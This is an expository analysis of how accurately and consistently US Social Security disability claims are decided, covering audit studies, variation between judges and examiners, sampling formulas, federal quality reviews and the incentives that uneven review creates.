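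The error rate in Social Security disability decisions was unknown until the early 2000s, when the most recent studies dated from the 1960s, according to *Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The summary introduced a 2004 audit by Hugo Benitez-Silva, Moshe Buchinsky and John Rust, *How Large Are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?* They used a survey of older Americans to compare the Social Security Administration's final decisions, after any appeals, with what applicants reported about their disability. Their model assumes that both are noisy but unbiased signals, meaning that each is sometimes wrong but neither leans towards "disabled" or "not disabled" on average.

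They estimated that about 20 per cent of the people who received awards were not disabled, and about 60 per cent of those refused were. Nagi also found a higher error rate among refusals, using very different evidence. But the second figure depends heavily on trusting the applicants. Someone refused benefits may overstate a limitation to justify having applied, even in a survey that cannot affect the claim. The survey's definition of disability may also be broader than the statute's.

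Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Disability Insurance*, also matched survey answers to administrative records and found that wrongful refusals were widespread. Work-disabled women were 12.8 percentage points more likely to be refused than work-disabled men, after controlling for health conditions, occupation and demographics. The difference arose because the agency judged women to have more remaining capacity for work, the same judgment that decides Carl's claim. This difference is an error by the agency only if men and women with the same capacity describe it in roughly the same way in the survey. If they do, readjudication could easily miss the agency's bias, because a second examiner may share it.

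### The reviewer's standard

Even when a reviewer has a settled view of the evidence, the accuracy rate they find depends on what they are asked. Suppose a judge finds that Carl can do light work and denies his claim. Carl's own doctor has written that he can stand for only two hours a day, and the judge's decision does not mention this. The reviewer finds the doctor convincing.

A reviewer making a fresh decision would limit Carl to sedentary work, grant the claim and record an error. The Appeals Council used this standard in the 1982 study. The standard counts every difference of opinion as an error, even when the judge's view was just as reasonable.

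Under a deferential standard, the reviewer asks only whether the judge could reasonably have reached the result. US law often phrases this as a requirement for "substantial evidence", meaning enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. Carl's scan and the government doctor's rating may well be enough, in which case the reviewer would record no error. The review programme that the agency began in October 1981 applied the Council's usual grounds for review, including this test, so its results were not comparable with those of the study that led to it.

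The judges and the Council agreed on 69 per cent of cases. If the Council had accepted half of the judges' other decisions as reasonable, and these had counted as accurate, the judges' accuracy rate would have been about 84 per cent. The study did not record how many of those decisions the Council would have accepted.

A third kind of reviewer predicts what a court would do. Federal courts generally gave more weight to a doctor who had examined the claimant than to one who had only read the file, as long as medical data supported the opinion. A reviewer might therefore expect a court to send Carl's case back because the judge ignored his doctor, and would record an error without deciding whether Carl was disabled. This standard helps an agency avoid losing in court, but it is almost useless for finding wrongful grants, since claimants who win don't sue. The same decision may also pass in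 one region and fail in another if their courts read the law differently.

A fresh decision is the best of the three for measuring consistency, and deference is fairer if the result will affect a judge's record. An agency that switches from one to the other can't compare its accuracy rates from before and after the change to show that its decisions have improved.

### Right outcomes for the wrong reasons

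The 1982 study also compared the reasons for decisions, and agreement on these was much lower. The Council would have granted 63 per cent of the cases that judges granted. But it would have used the same ground in only 41 per cent of the cases that judges granted under the Medical Listings, and in 38 per cent of those they granted under the tables of age, education and work experience. The figure was significantly lower for other grounds.

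An audit that checks only outcomes will pass some decisions that rest on bad reasoning. For example, a reviewer may reject an examiner's argument that a normal scan proves a claimant's pain is mild, but record no error because the reviewer also finds the claimant fit for light work.

An examiner can also weigh everything in the file carefully and still refuse someone who is disabled, because a hospital never sent its records. More training in weighing evidence would not have prevented this error, but a second request to the hospital might have. A reviewer who records the outcome and the reasoning separately can see which remedy is needed.

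To do that, the reviewer needs a decision that gives reasons. Judges could once grant a claim on a short preprinted form that did not state the basis for the decision. Denying a claim took more writing, and many critics thought the form encouraged judges to grant. The agency began phasing out these forms in January 1982.

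## How far the outcome depends on who decides

An auditor can learn a lot about decision-makers without knowing the right answer to any claim, as long as they all draw their claims from the same pool. Suppose the hearing office that receives Carl's appeal gives each new case to the next judge in turn. Over a year, every judge should get roughly the same mix of bad backs, depression and thin medical records. If one judge grants far more claims than another, the difference is probably due to chance or the judges themselves rather than the claims.

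### How much chance can explain

Take a judge whose true grant rate is 55 per cent, meaning the rate she would settle at if she decided an unlimited number of claims from the pool. In a year of 500 decisions, her recorded rate will be a little higher or lower, depending on which claims she happens to get. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference:

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

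In about 95 years out of 100, her recorded rate will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. That is about 4.4 points either way, or between 51 and 59 per cent. The margin is wider when comparing two judges, because luck affects both their rates. If one grants 52 per cent in a year and the other 58, the two could easily have the same true rate.

Comparing many judges requires even more care. If 1,360 judges all had a true rate of 55 per cent, about 68 would fall outside the 4.4-point band in any given year by chance.

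### Judges' grant rates

The differences between real judges are far too large to be due to chance. *Statistical Appendix to Report on Achieving Greater Consistency in Social Security Disability* (Krent and Morris, 2013), a study for the Administrative Conference, analysed 1,509 judges' records for fiscal years 2009 to 2011. It left out any year in which a judge closed fewer than 200 cases. The average judge granted 56 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and 95 per cent of the yearly rates fell between 26 and 85 per cent.

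These judges closed an average of 539 cases a year, so the formula above gives a standard error of about 2.1 points. Subtracting the variance due to chance (the square of the standard error) from the total variance leaves 15² − 2.1², or about 14.8², so removing chance barely changes the spread. The formula may slightly understate chance variation, since each judge's rate varied more from month to month than it predicts. Using the monthly variation instead raises the standard error for a year to perhaps 3.5 points, which is still small next to 15.

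Extreme rates also tended to last. Of the 25 judges who were in the top 1 per cent in at least one year, 10 were there in two or more. Hardly any would have returned if they had been there by luck.

Krent and Morris divided grants by all closed cases, including the 15 per cent that judges dismissed without a decision. The average grant rate would be about 66 per cent if only decided claims were counted. Their data did not identify hearing offices, so part of the 15-point spread could come from differences between places. An office in a mining area may receive stronger claims than one in a university town.

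Comparing judges within one office avoids that problem. *Inconsistency and Angst in District Court Resolution of Social Security Disability Appeals* (Krent and Morris, 2016), cited by Ho and colleagues, describes two judges who worked in the same hearing office with the same population of claimants. One granted 89 per cent of claims and the other 19 per cent. If they drew from the same pool, at least 70 in every 100 claimants would have had a different result from the other judge. Anyone who searches enough offices will find an extreme pair like this, but chance alone could not produce a 70-point gap at ordinary caseloads.

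### Adjusting for the mix of cases

An analyst can estimate the usual gap between judges by using a statistical model to compare how they would decide similar claims. In *Social Security Disability* (2017), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did this with 3.3 million decisions from fiscal years 2007 to 2015. Its model held constant the claimant's age and impairment, whether the claimant had a representative, the hearing office, local economic conditions and other factors.

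Judges at the 95th percentile had grant rates 55 points above those at the 5th before adjustment, and 46 points above after it. A typical claim had a 42 per cent chance of success with a low-granting judge and an 88 per cent chance with a high-granting one. The corresponding gap between hearing offices was 19 points, so the outcome depended much more on the judge than on the office.

The model had no measure of how severe a claimant's impairment was, how much capacity for work remained, or how physical the claimant's past jobs had been. Carl's case depends on these facts. Rotation makes the omission less serious because it should spread severe cases evenly among the judges in an office, even if no one has recorded the severity.

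An analyst can also adjust for too much. GAO's model adjusted for the use of medical and vocational experts, but a judge has some say over whether to call one. If a sceptical judge calls more experts and then denies more claims, adjusting for their use removes part of the difference between judges that the analyst wants to measure.

### Checking that assignment was random

The agency's manual lists eleven exceptions to rotation, including cases of terminally ill claimants and cases that come back on remand. A claimant may also get a new judge if they miss a hearing, or if they insist on a hearing in person and the judge refuses to travel.

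French and Song (2012) dealt with these exceptions in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, a study of 1.78 million cases that 1,497 judges heard in the 1990s. They removed cases decided without a hearing, which are often the expedited ones, and compared only cases assigned in the same office on the same day. They also classified each case by the judge who first received it, even if another judge decided it, because claimants can sometimes influence a later reassignment. The judge who first received the case also decided it 96 per cent of the time.

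They then tested whether the assignment of judges looked random. Claimants' age, sex, earnings, diagnosis and similar characteristics explained 3.9 per cent of the variation in who won, but only 0.02 per cent of the variation in how generous the assigned judge was. Claimants with mental disorders got slightly stricter judges, but the difference was less than a fifth of a percentage point. The test can't rule out sorting on unrecorded characteristics, though if an office had steered hard cases to particular judges, claimants' ages or diagnoses would probably have differed between judges.

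French and Song found a smaller spread than GAO, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. GAO's 46-point gap implies a standard deviation of about 14 if the rates follow a bell curve. Part of the difference may be real, because the studies cover different decades, but French and Song's method probably also lowered their figure. They compared each judge's decision with the average for that office and day. There were fewer than four cases for each office and day, so the judge's own decision made up a large part of that average.

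Assignment to a judge whose measured allowance rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a claimant's chance of having benefits three years later by 7.6 points. The effect is less than 10 points mainly because many people whom a strict judge refuses appeal or apply again. Over 60 per cent of those denied by a judge were receiving benefits within ten years. For them, the strict judge delayed benefits, which could still mean years without income.

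### Whether the spread has narrowed

The most recent figures, for fiscal year 2023, come from *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), a report by the SSA's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. Among 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases, grant rates ranged from 6 to 95 per cent, with an average of 57. In 2010 the range was 9 to 100 per cent. The report also describes two judges in the same office with rates of 91 and 21 per cent, though its tables are inconsistent about where some of the judges sat.

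The gap between the highest and lowest grant rates has hardly changed, falling from 91 to 89 percentage points, but it depends on just two judges each year. The number of judges granting more than 70 per cent of cases fell by two-thirds, which looks like better evidence that judges' grant rates have moved closer together.

The fall in the number of judges granting more than 70 per cent of claims is weaker evidence that their rates have converged than it looks, because the average rate fell as well. Judges granted 67 per cent of decided claims in 2010, according to an earlier inspector general's report, *The Social Security Administration's Review of Administrative Law Judges' Decisions* (2012). If the rates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points in both years, a drop in the average from 67 to 57 per cent would reduce the share of judges above 70 per cent from 42 to 19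 per cent. There were also about 15 per cent fewer judges in the comparison by 2023. Together these changes would cut the number above 70 per cent by about three-fifths, even if the spread of rates had not narrowed.

A gap between percentiles is a better measure, since it doesn't change when every judge's rate falls by the same amount. GAO's adjusted gap shrank from 50 points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, but GAO could not determine whether the change was statistically significant, and the unadjusted gap stayed fairly constant. Agency officials attributed the narrowing to new quality reviews, closer public scrutiny and better data for judges. On this evidence, the spread had narrowed only modestly, if at all, by 2015, while judges as a group had become considerably stricter.

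### State examiners

State agency examiners decide many more claims than judges do, and the same method works for them. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2012) covers 2.1 million applications for Disability Insurance that about 8,700 examiners decided in 2005 and 2006. The researchers interviewed managers at twelve state agency offices, who said that software assigned nearly all cases to the next available examiner. The main exceptions were terminal illnesses and, in some offices, training caseloads built around one type of impairment. Once the researchers controlled for the type of impairment, adding other applicant characteristics did not significantly change their results, as one would expect if assignment was otherwise random.

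For each applicant, they calculated the assigned examiner's grant rate, the share of other applicants' claims that the examiner approved. They left out the applicant's own claim because including it would have made the outcome part of the measure used to explain it. They followed each applicant for four to six years. Having an examiner with a grant rate 10 percentage points higher raised the chance of eventually receiving benefits by 2.3 percentage points.

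Over the whole range, from an examiner who approves nobody to one who approves everybody, that comes to 23 points. Maestas and colleagues conclude that the final outcome depended on the examiner for 23 per cent of applicants. Another 57 per cent would have received benefits whichever examiner they got, many of them only after an appeal, and 20 per cent would never have received them. The initial decision alone depended on the examiner for 60 per cent of applicants. Appeals evidently undo much of the difference between examiners, but about 35 per cent of the people refused did not appeal to a judge.

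The 23 per cent figure counts every applicant whom the strictest and most generous examiners imaginable would treat differently, but most examiners are close to their office's average. If every applicant had an average examiner instead, the final outcome would change for about 2 per cent of them, or roughly 40,000 of the people in the study.

Carl has both a mental disorder and a musculoskeletal problem. The examiner mattered most for conditions where the evidence leaves the most to judgment. The final outcome depended on the examiner for 32 per cent of applicants with mental disorders, twice the share for those with musculoskeletal problems such as back pain.

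### Correcting for small caseloads

Examiners' grant rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which fell to 6 after adjustment for case mix within each office. Some of the remaining variation is due to chance. The average examiner in the study made about 250 decisions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for that examiner's grant rate. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a true standard deviation of roughly 5 points.

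For an examiner with only 30 decisions the standard error is nearly 9 points, so a list of the most extreme examiners will contain many who have simply decided few cases. The usual correction, known as shrinkage, pulls each recorded rate towards the average, and pulls harder when there are fewer cases:

corrected rate = average + w × (recorded rate − average)

w = true variance ÷ (true variance + chance variance)

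Suppose examiners approve 36 per cent of claims on average, the true spread between them is 5 points, and one examiner has approved 18 claims out of 30, or 60 per cent. The true variance is 25 and the chance variance about 77, so w is about 0.25 and the corrected rate is 42 per cent. If the examiner had approved 60 per cent of 250 claims, the corrected rate would be about 54 per cent. When Maestas and colleagues applied a correction of this kind, the range of examiners' rates narrowed from 2–100 per cent to 14–75 per cent, but their main results barely changed.

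### What a gap in grant rates leaves open

People who accept these numbers disagree about what they mean. *What Should We Do about Social Security Disability Appeals?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that such gaps are incompatible with accurate decisions. It quotes six scholars who concluded in 1978 that the outcome "depends more on who decides the case than on what the facts are". The inspector general's 2025 report concludes that a high or low grant rate does not by itself indicate error.

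The inspector general's staff asked 27 hearing office employees why grant rates differ. Twelve mentioned differences in how judges read the evidence, nine mentioned access to healthcare and seven mentioned local demographics. Healthcare access and demographics may well explain differences between offices, but they can't explain a large gap between two judges in the same office who take cases in rotation.

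The report also relies on reviews by the Appeals Council, which agreed with most of the 24 highest- and lowest-granting judges in more than 70 per cent of the decisions it reviewed. But the Council applied the deferential substantial-evidence standard, which either a grant or a denial of Carl's claim could meet. Claimants also rarely appeal a grant, so for a judge who grants 95 per cent of claims, the Council's reviews may mostly concern the few denials.

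Both positions can be right because they define error differently. If every claim has one correct answer, the judges who granted 89 and 19 per cent of claims must have an average error rate of at least 35 per cent. Under the Council's standard, both judges could pass nearly every review. Cato's argument is stronger from the point of view of a claimant, who gets benefits from one judge and nothing from the other.

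Even on the stricter definition, the gap does not show which judge is wrong. The judge granting 89 per cent may believe claimants too readily, or the one granting 19 per cent may dismiss pain that doesn't show on a scan. A judge close to the average isn't necessarily accurate either, since the average is only what the other judges do. An extreme rate can also be a sign of misconduct. David Daugherty, a judge who approved nearly every claim before him, went to prison for fraud. Ho and colleagues suggest targeted review where disparities are large, which could show whether a judge has misunderstood the policy or the policy itself is unclear.

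Removing the gap would not make the decisions right either, since judges who agree can share the same mistake. Similar grant rates can also hide disagreement. Two judges who each grant half of the same claims might choose entirely different halves. Both the examiner study and French and Song's study assume that a more generous decider would approve every claim that a stricter one would. The 1982 readjudication study gives some reason to doubt this, since the stricter Appeals Council would still have granted some claims that judges denied. If examiners differ in the same way, the outcome depends on the examiner for more than 23 per cent of applicants. Finding the true share requires having different examiners decide the same files, because it can't be worked out from grant rates alone.

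## Sampling decisions: federal review of the state disability agencies

An agency can afford to check only some of its files, and how it picks them determines what it can learn.

### Random, stratified and targeted selection

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. If reviewers find errors in 5 per cent of the files they draw, 5 per cent is also the best estimate for the files they didn't draw, within a margin of sampling error.

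An agency can use a stratified sample, like the one in the 1982 readjudication study, to learn as much about a small state as a large one, or as much about grants as about denials. Because the agency samples some groups at a higher rate than others, the analyst has to weight the results.

Suppose a state decides 10,000 claims in three months, granting 3,600 and denying 6,400. Reviewers draw 70 of each and find two errors among the grants and five among the denials. Counting all 140 files equally gives an accuracy rate of 95.0 per cent. But each sampled grant represents about 51 decisions (3,600 ÷ 70) and each sampled denial about 91 (6,400 ÷ 70). The estimated number of errors in the state is therefore:

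(2 × 51.4) + (5 × 91.4) ≈ 560

That is 5.6 per cent of 10,000 decisions, so the weighted accuracy rate is 94.4 per cent.

In targeted review, the agency picks cases it suspects were decided wrongly. Reviewers find more errors per file than they would in a random sample, but the results describe only the files picked. In fiscal year 2024, the agency's targeted review of denials at reconsideration sent back 15.5 per cent of 26,388 cases, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FY 2024*. The return rate for all such denials would probably be much lower.

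Weighting can't fix this if some cases had no chance of selection, because no file in the sample represents them. An agency can avoid the problem by also drawing a few cases at random from those that raised no suspicion. If it reviews one in a hundred of them, each reviewed case counts as a hundred, and the agency can estimate the overall rate, though with a wide margin of error.

### How many files an accuracy rate needs

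The standard error used earlier to compare judges also gives the number of files a random sample needs:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the accuracy rate the agency expects, m is the margin of error it will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If accuracy is near 95 per cent, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 73 files:

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 73

A margin of 2 points requires about 456 files. Because the formula squares the margin, making it two and a half times narrower takes more than six times as many files. The formula doesn't include the size of the programme, so unless the sample is a large part of the caseload, 456 files give nearly the same precision for a state with 20,000 decisions as for one with 200,000.

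The formula becomes unreliable when there are few errors to count. At 95 per cent accuracy, 73 files contain only three or four errors, and a symmetrical margin can extend past 100 per cent. (Very rare errors need different methods.)

Estimating a separate rate for each examiner requires many file reviews because each examiner needs a sample large enough to satisfy the formula. For an examiner who makes 250 decisions a year, a 5-point margin for the year's decisions would take 57 files, and a 2-point margin would take 162. These samples are a little smaller than they would otherwise need to be because they make up a sizeable part of the caseload.

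The study covered about 8,700 examiners in 2005 and 2006. Reviewing 57 files a year for each would require about 500,000 reviews. This would cost about $83 million at roughly $168 a review, the average direct cost of the federal reviews of grants described below. Even then, the agency could barely distinguish an examiner who is right 95 per cent of the time from one who is right 90 per cent.

### The random quality sample

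To measure each state's accuracy, the Social Security Administration randomly selects about 70 grants and 70 denials from the state's initial decisions every quarter and reviews them before they become final. It then weights the results by the state's actual numbers of grants and denials. This takes about 28,000 reviews a year across fifty states. For a state with 95 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points for a quarter's 140 files and about 1.8 for a year's 560, or slightly more after weighting.

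The agency calculates two accuracy rates from these reviews. Performance accuracy is the share of cases that reviewers don't return to the state, whether for a wrong decision or missing evidence. Decisional accuracy counts a returned case as an error only if the correction changes the result or the state hasn't corrected it within 90 days of the end of the quarter.

Suppose an examiner denies Carl's claim without getting his hospital report. A reviewer returns the file, the examiner obtains the report within the deadline, and Carl still appears fit for light work. The case lowers the state's performance accuracy but leaves its decisional accuracy unchanged.

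The Social Security Administration's regulation *Performance accuracy standard* sets a target of 97 per cent for performance accuracy, which it equates with 99 per cent decisional accuracy, and a minimum of 90.6 per cent. But in its annual performance reports the agency has used 97 per cent as the target for decisional accuracy, which is much easier to reach. The *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* lists the target as met in fiscal year 2025, when state agencies achieved 97.8 per cent decisional accuracy. Their error rate of 2.2 per cent was more than twice the 1 per cent implied by the regulation's target.

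The Social Security Administration's *DDS Quality Performance Standards* (2024) confuses performance accuracy with decisional accuracy. It sets a decisional accuracy standard of 97 per cent "with a corresponding decision accuracy rate of 99 percent", which makes sense only if the 97 per cent figure is for performance accuracy.

Decisional accuracy rose from 96 per cent in fiscal year 2020 to 97.8 per cent in 2024, and stayed there in 2025. The national sample is large enough to rule out chance, but reviewers may have become more lenient, or the mix of claims may have become easier to decide. At the 2025 rate, about 52,000 of the year's 2.36 million initial decisions were wrong by the reviewers' standard.

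Examiners in the same office differ a lot in their grant rates, so such high accuracy probably means that reviewers often accept either result when the file could support both. Reviewers also follow the same written instructions as examiners, so they will miss any errors that the instructions cause.

### When a state misses the threshold

A state can face formal penalties only if it misses the accuracy threshold and at least one of two processing-time thresholds for two consecutive quarters. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets the processing-time thresholds at an average of 49.5 days for Disability Insurance and 57.9 days for Supplemental Security Income.

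These times start when the state agency receives the file, so they aren't directly comparable with the national average of 226 days for an initial claim. But that average is so much longer that most states presumably miss both time thresholds. If so, only the accuracy threshold still matters in practice.

Requiring two consecutive quarters below 90.6 per cent protects states from unlucky samples. If the weights are ignored, a state falls below that threshold when reviewers return at least 14 of its 140 files. A state whose true performance accuracy is 93 per cent would fall below it in about 11 per cent of quarters, but in only about 1 per cent of pairs of consecutive quarters. The rule also takes longer to identify some weak states. A state with a true rate of 88 per cent would fall below the threshold in about 80 per cent of quarters, but in only about 64 per cent of pairs of consecutive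 quarters.

As a first formal step, the Social Security Administration sends the state a written notice and then provides up to twelve months of support, according to the regulations reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Action we will take if a State agency does not meet the standards* (2023). Under the Administration's *Substantial Failure* rules, the state then has three months when it does not have to meet the thresholds. If it again misses the accuracy threshold and another threshold for two consecutive quarters within the next year, the Administration proposes a finding of substantial failure, and the state can ask for a hearing.

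If the finding stands, the federal government takes over the state's disability decisions at least 180 days later. The Secretary of Labor must also be satisfied with the arrangements for displaced state staff. If the support lasts a full year, the process takes at least 33 months from the start of the first bad quarter, not counting the hearing.

In practice, the agency can respond earlier and less formally. Under the Social Security Administration's *DDS Standards of Performance* (2025), a federal office works with any state that falls below 90.6 per cent to find the cause and plan corrections. The office also monitors staffing, backlogs and output for early signs of problems.

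Some of the reasons a state misses the threshold may be federal. The Social Security Administration decides when the state agencies may hire (Social Security Advisory Board, 2025). A state that falls short because it has too few examiners could fairly blame the agency that is threatening to take over its work.

### Pre-effectuation review of grants

The random sample measures accuracy but corrects few of the country's errors, because it includes only about one in 84 initial decisions. Pre-effectuation review is much larger and is meant to stop mistaken grants before the government starts paying.

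*Disability Determinations*, the statute as published by the Social Security Administration, requires federal staff to review at least half of the grants that state agencies make on Disability Insurance applications before those grants take effect. As far as feasible, staff must choose the grants "most likely to be incorrect". Congress set the share at 15 per cent for fiscal year 1981, then raised it to 35 per cent, and to half in 1990. The U.S. Code has required review of the same share of adults' Supplemental Security Income grants since fiscal year 2008.

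The agency uses a statistical model to select grants for review. Analysts typically build such a model by fitting a formula to past grants that reviewers have checked. The formula relates facts about each claim, such as the claimant's age and impairment, to whether the reviewer found an error. It is then used to estimate the probability that each new grant is wrong, so the agency can rank the grants and review the riskiest half.

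The fiscal year 2024 results in the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* are consistent with this kind of targeting. The agency reviewed 72 per cent of grants to people claiming under both programmes and 44 per cent of those for Disability Insurance alone. It expected to reverse 2.2 per cent of the first group and 1.5 per cent of the second. It also reviewed reconsideration grants more heavily than initial grants, and again found more errors among them.

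This comparison can't show how well the model ranks individual claims within a group. The random sample could, because it includes about 14,000 grants a year regardless of score. If low-scoring grants in that sample were wrong as often as high-scoring ones, the model would be no better than chance. The random sample is also useful for updating the model. Analysts who used only the cases the model had selected would never discover errors of a kind it had always scored as safe.

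A reviewer who finds a problem returns the case to the state agency for correction. The examiner may need to get more evidence, change the date the disability began, or reverse the decision. Federal staff reviewed 354,496 grants and returned 14,616, or 4.1 per cent. The agency expected 5,707 of these to become denials and the rest, about three-fifths, to remain grants.

The claimant can appeal a reversal. The agency estimated that only 3,143 of the 5,707 claimants would remain denied after all appeals, so about 45 per cent would eventually get benefits. In some of these cases a condition will have worsened or new evidence will have appeared, but in others the original examiner was probably right and the review delayed benefits for someone entitled to them.

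The annual report overstates what the reviews found. It says reviewers found "no deficiency" in 98.3 per cent of Disability Insurance decisions, but they returned 4.4 per cent of those cases as deficient. The 98.3 per cent is the share they did not expect to reverse. In its report for fiscal year 2023, the Social Security Administration more accurately described the equivalent figure as the share of decisions that were "supportable".

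Both reports also present the figure as the error rate for all favourable decisions, but it covers only those reviewed. If the model works, the unreviewed grants should contain fewer errors. Yet the national random sample shows a higher error rate, 2.2 per cent in 2024, than the supposedly riskiest grants. The random sample also counts late corrections as errors, which may explain some of the difference. The rest would have to come from denials, which only the random sample includes. If at most 1.5 per cent of initial grants were wrong and a little over a third of claims were granted, at least about 2.6 per cent of denials must have been wrong.

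### How the agency calculates savings per dollar

Each year the agency tells Congress how much pre-effectuation review saves. It estimates the present value of the lifetime benefits that the government will no longer pay because of denials expected to survive all appeals. It then divides this total by the cost of the reviews and the resulting appeals. In the table, the Disability Insurance column includes people who claimed under both programmes, and the counts include a small number of decisions to continue existing benefits.

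| Fiscal year 2024 | Disability Insurance | Supplemental Security Income only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 269,286 | 88,885 | 358,171 |
| Expected reversals | 4,677 | 1,055 | 5,732 |
| Still refused after appeals | 2,490 | 666 | 3,156 |
| Estimated lifetime savings | $885 million | $34 million | $919 million |
| Cost, including appeals | $63 million | $10 million | $74 million |
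| Savings per dollar | $14.0 | $3.3 | $12.5 |

Most of the savings come from very few people. The agency reviews about 113 decisions for each one that ends in a lasting refusal, but a lasting refusal in Disability Insurance saves about $355,000, including spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance that recipients eventually receive. A refusal that affects only Supplemental Security Income saves about $51,000.

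Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, slightly reduces the savings. In 2005 the Social Security Administration forecast that reviewing Supplemental Security Income grants would save Medicaid nearly $639 million over ten years. The 2024 estimate is a net federal cost of $9 million. Since 2014, states have been able to cover most low-income adults, whether or not they are disabled, and the federal government pays a larger share of the cost for this group. Someone who loses a disability claim may therefore still get Medicaid, at greater federal expense.

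The ratio is an average, so it doesn't show whether reviewing more grants would be worthwhile. If the model ranks cases well, the next grants on the list should contain fewer errors. But a Disability Insurance review costs about $189 before any appeal, so reviews break even if roughly one in 1,900 leads to a lasting refusal, and the current rate is about one in 108. On the agency's figures, reviewing well over half of these grants would probably still save money.

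More seriously, the calculation counts every lasting refusal as a saving, including mistaken ones. Some claimants whose grants the agency reverses will be disabled but too ill or discouraged to appeal. If a fifth of the lasting refusals were wrong, about 630 disabled people would have lost an average of $291,000 each in benefits and health cover. Removing those cases would still leave savings of about $10 per dollar spent. So the review very probably saves the government money, but this ratio is almost useless for judging whether the reversals are correct.

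The estimate also leaves out several effects of the reviews. It places no value on the extra wait for the roughly 340,000 people whose grants passed review. The agency describes an allowance for appeals but none for new applications, although many people who lose a claim apply again. The estimate also excludes two possible offsetting effects: feedback might improve examiners' work, and the reviews might make examiners more reluctant to grant claims.

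### Audits and recent changes

GAO's *SSA Could Increase Savings by Refining Its Selection of Cases for Disability* (2016) criticised what SSA counts as an error in continuing disability reviews, the periodic checks on whether recipients are still disabled. SSA sampled these decisions for quality but left errors in dates out of the accuracy rate. If an examiner correctly found that someone had recovered but chose the wrong month to end the benefit, the decision counted as accurate even though the payments were wrong. GAO also found that SSA did not analyse its errors thoroughly.

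In March 2026 the Social Security Administration announced that it would move the medical part of these reviews from the states to a federal unit so that state examiners could concentrate on new claims. NTD's *Social Security Takes Full Control of Medical Disability Reviews to Speed Benefits* (2026) reported that state offices had done this work for decades. There were about 401,000 full medical reviews in fiscal year 2025, and the target for 2026 was 600,000.

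The move also weakens an external check, because the Social Security Administration will now be reviewing its own staff's decisions in these cases. The statute requires it to review enough decisions continuing benefits to ensure their accuracy, but only for decisions made by state agencies. It sets no minimum for how many of the federal decisions must be reviewed, although the agency's accuracy standards do apply to federal sites.

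The agency also cut its regional offices from ten to four in fiscal year 2025. It plans to use more federal teams for selected types of case while the states work through their backlog of new claims.

The agency is also asking the states to decide claims faster. It wants their output per year of one person's work to rise 20 per cent, from 276 cases in fiscal year 2025 to 332 in 2027, and the average initial claim to take 140 days instead of 226. The same performance report lists decisional accuracy among the measures being discontinued. The regulations still require the quarterly sample, so the agency should still know the accuracy rate. But the report sets no target for the accuracy of states' disability decisions in 2026 or 2027, so a fall in quality as output rises would no longer show up as a missed target.

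## Reviewing grants more closely than denials

Federal staff must check at least half of the Disability Insurance grants that state agencies make, but this requirement does not cover denials. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration similarly reviewed grants by its judges who approved many claims, and left claimants to appeal denials themselves.

### Why agencies look harder at grants

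In most federal agencies a hearing has two sides, and an agency representative who thinks the judge decided wrongly can appeal. A Social Security hearing normally has only the claimant's side, so the agency has to look for mistaken grants itself. The Department of Health and Human Services, then the agency's parent department, gave this explanation in comments printed with GAO's *Social Security's Bellmon Reviews* (1989). From 1983 to 1986 the agency did send representatives to some hearings, and they could suggest grants for the Appeals Council to review, according to *The Fourth Bite at the Apple* (Koch and Koplow, 1988), a study of the Council.

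The other reason is cost, because a wrong grant can run for decades and the agency can normally stop it only by a separate decision to end the benefit. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, published an estimate that failings in the judges' system led to likely unwarranted grants between 2005 and 2014 that would cost more than $72 billion in lifetime payments. The Cato Institute's *What We Should Do about Social Security Disability* instead blames the statute and an outdated hearing system for the expense. If that is right, closer review of judges would recover only part of the money.

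One argument for checking denials is that many claimants never appeal them. In the mid-1980s, claimants appealed only about half of judges' denials to the Appeals Council, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Stieberger v. Heckler* (1985). The rest became final without review. Someone wrongly denied can apply again, but may never recover the benefits for the months in between, and may by then have lost the work-based insurance that Disability Insurance requires.

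Koch and Koplow argued that the agency should review close denials more closely than close grants. A person on the borderline of disability would probably earn little anyway, so a mistaken grant costs the economy little, and everyone who pays into the programme shares the expense. The claimant bears the cost of a mistaken denial alone. Koch and Koplow adapted their diagram of these costs from Mashaw, who had seen no strong reason to treat one kind of error as generally worse. Their disagreement with Mashaw is mostly about values, since neither side had measured what a wrongful denial costs the claimant. They limited their argument to close cases, and for glaring errors they too had no reason to think one kind worse.

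### What uneven review rewards

Reviewing grants more than denials can also change the decisions themselves. Take a judge who cares only about avoiding corrections. Let p be the chance that the claimant is disabled, g the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong grant, and d the chance that someone catches a wrong denial. A grant leads to a correction with probability (1 − p) × g, and a denial with probability p × d. Granting is the safer choice when:

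p > g ÷ (g + d)

If g and d are equal, the judge grants whenever disability is more likely than not, which also produces the fewest errors. But if reviewers catch half of wrong grants (g = 0.5) and only one in twenty wrong denials comes to light (d = 0.05), the judge should grant only when the chance of disability is above 91 per cent.

If the judge puts Carl's chance of being disabled at 70 per cent, granting his claim carries a 15 per cent risk of correction (0.3 × 0.5), and denying it carries a 3.5 per cent risk (0.7 × 0.05). The judge therefore denies the claim, although the denial is probably wrong. If appeals raise d to 0.4, the threshold falls to 56 per cent and Carl gets his benefits. Appeals can therefore remove most of the distortion if claimants use them and the judge learns the results. The distortion would be worst for claimants whom the judge expects not to appeal.

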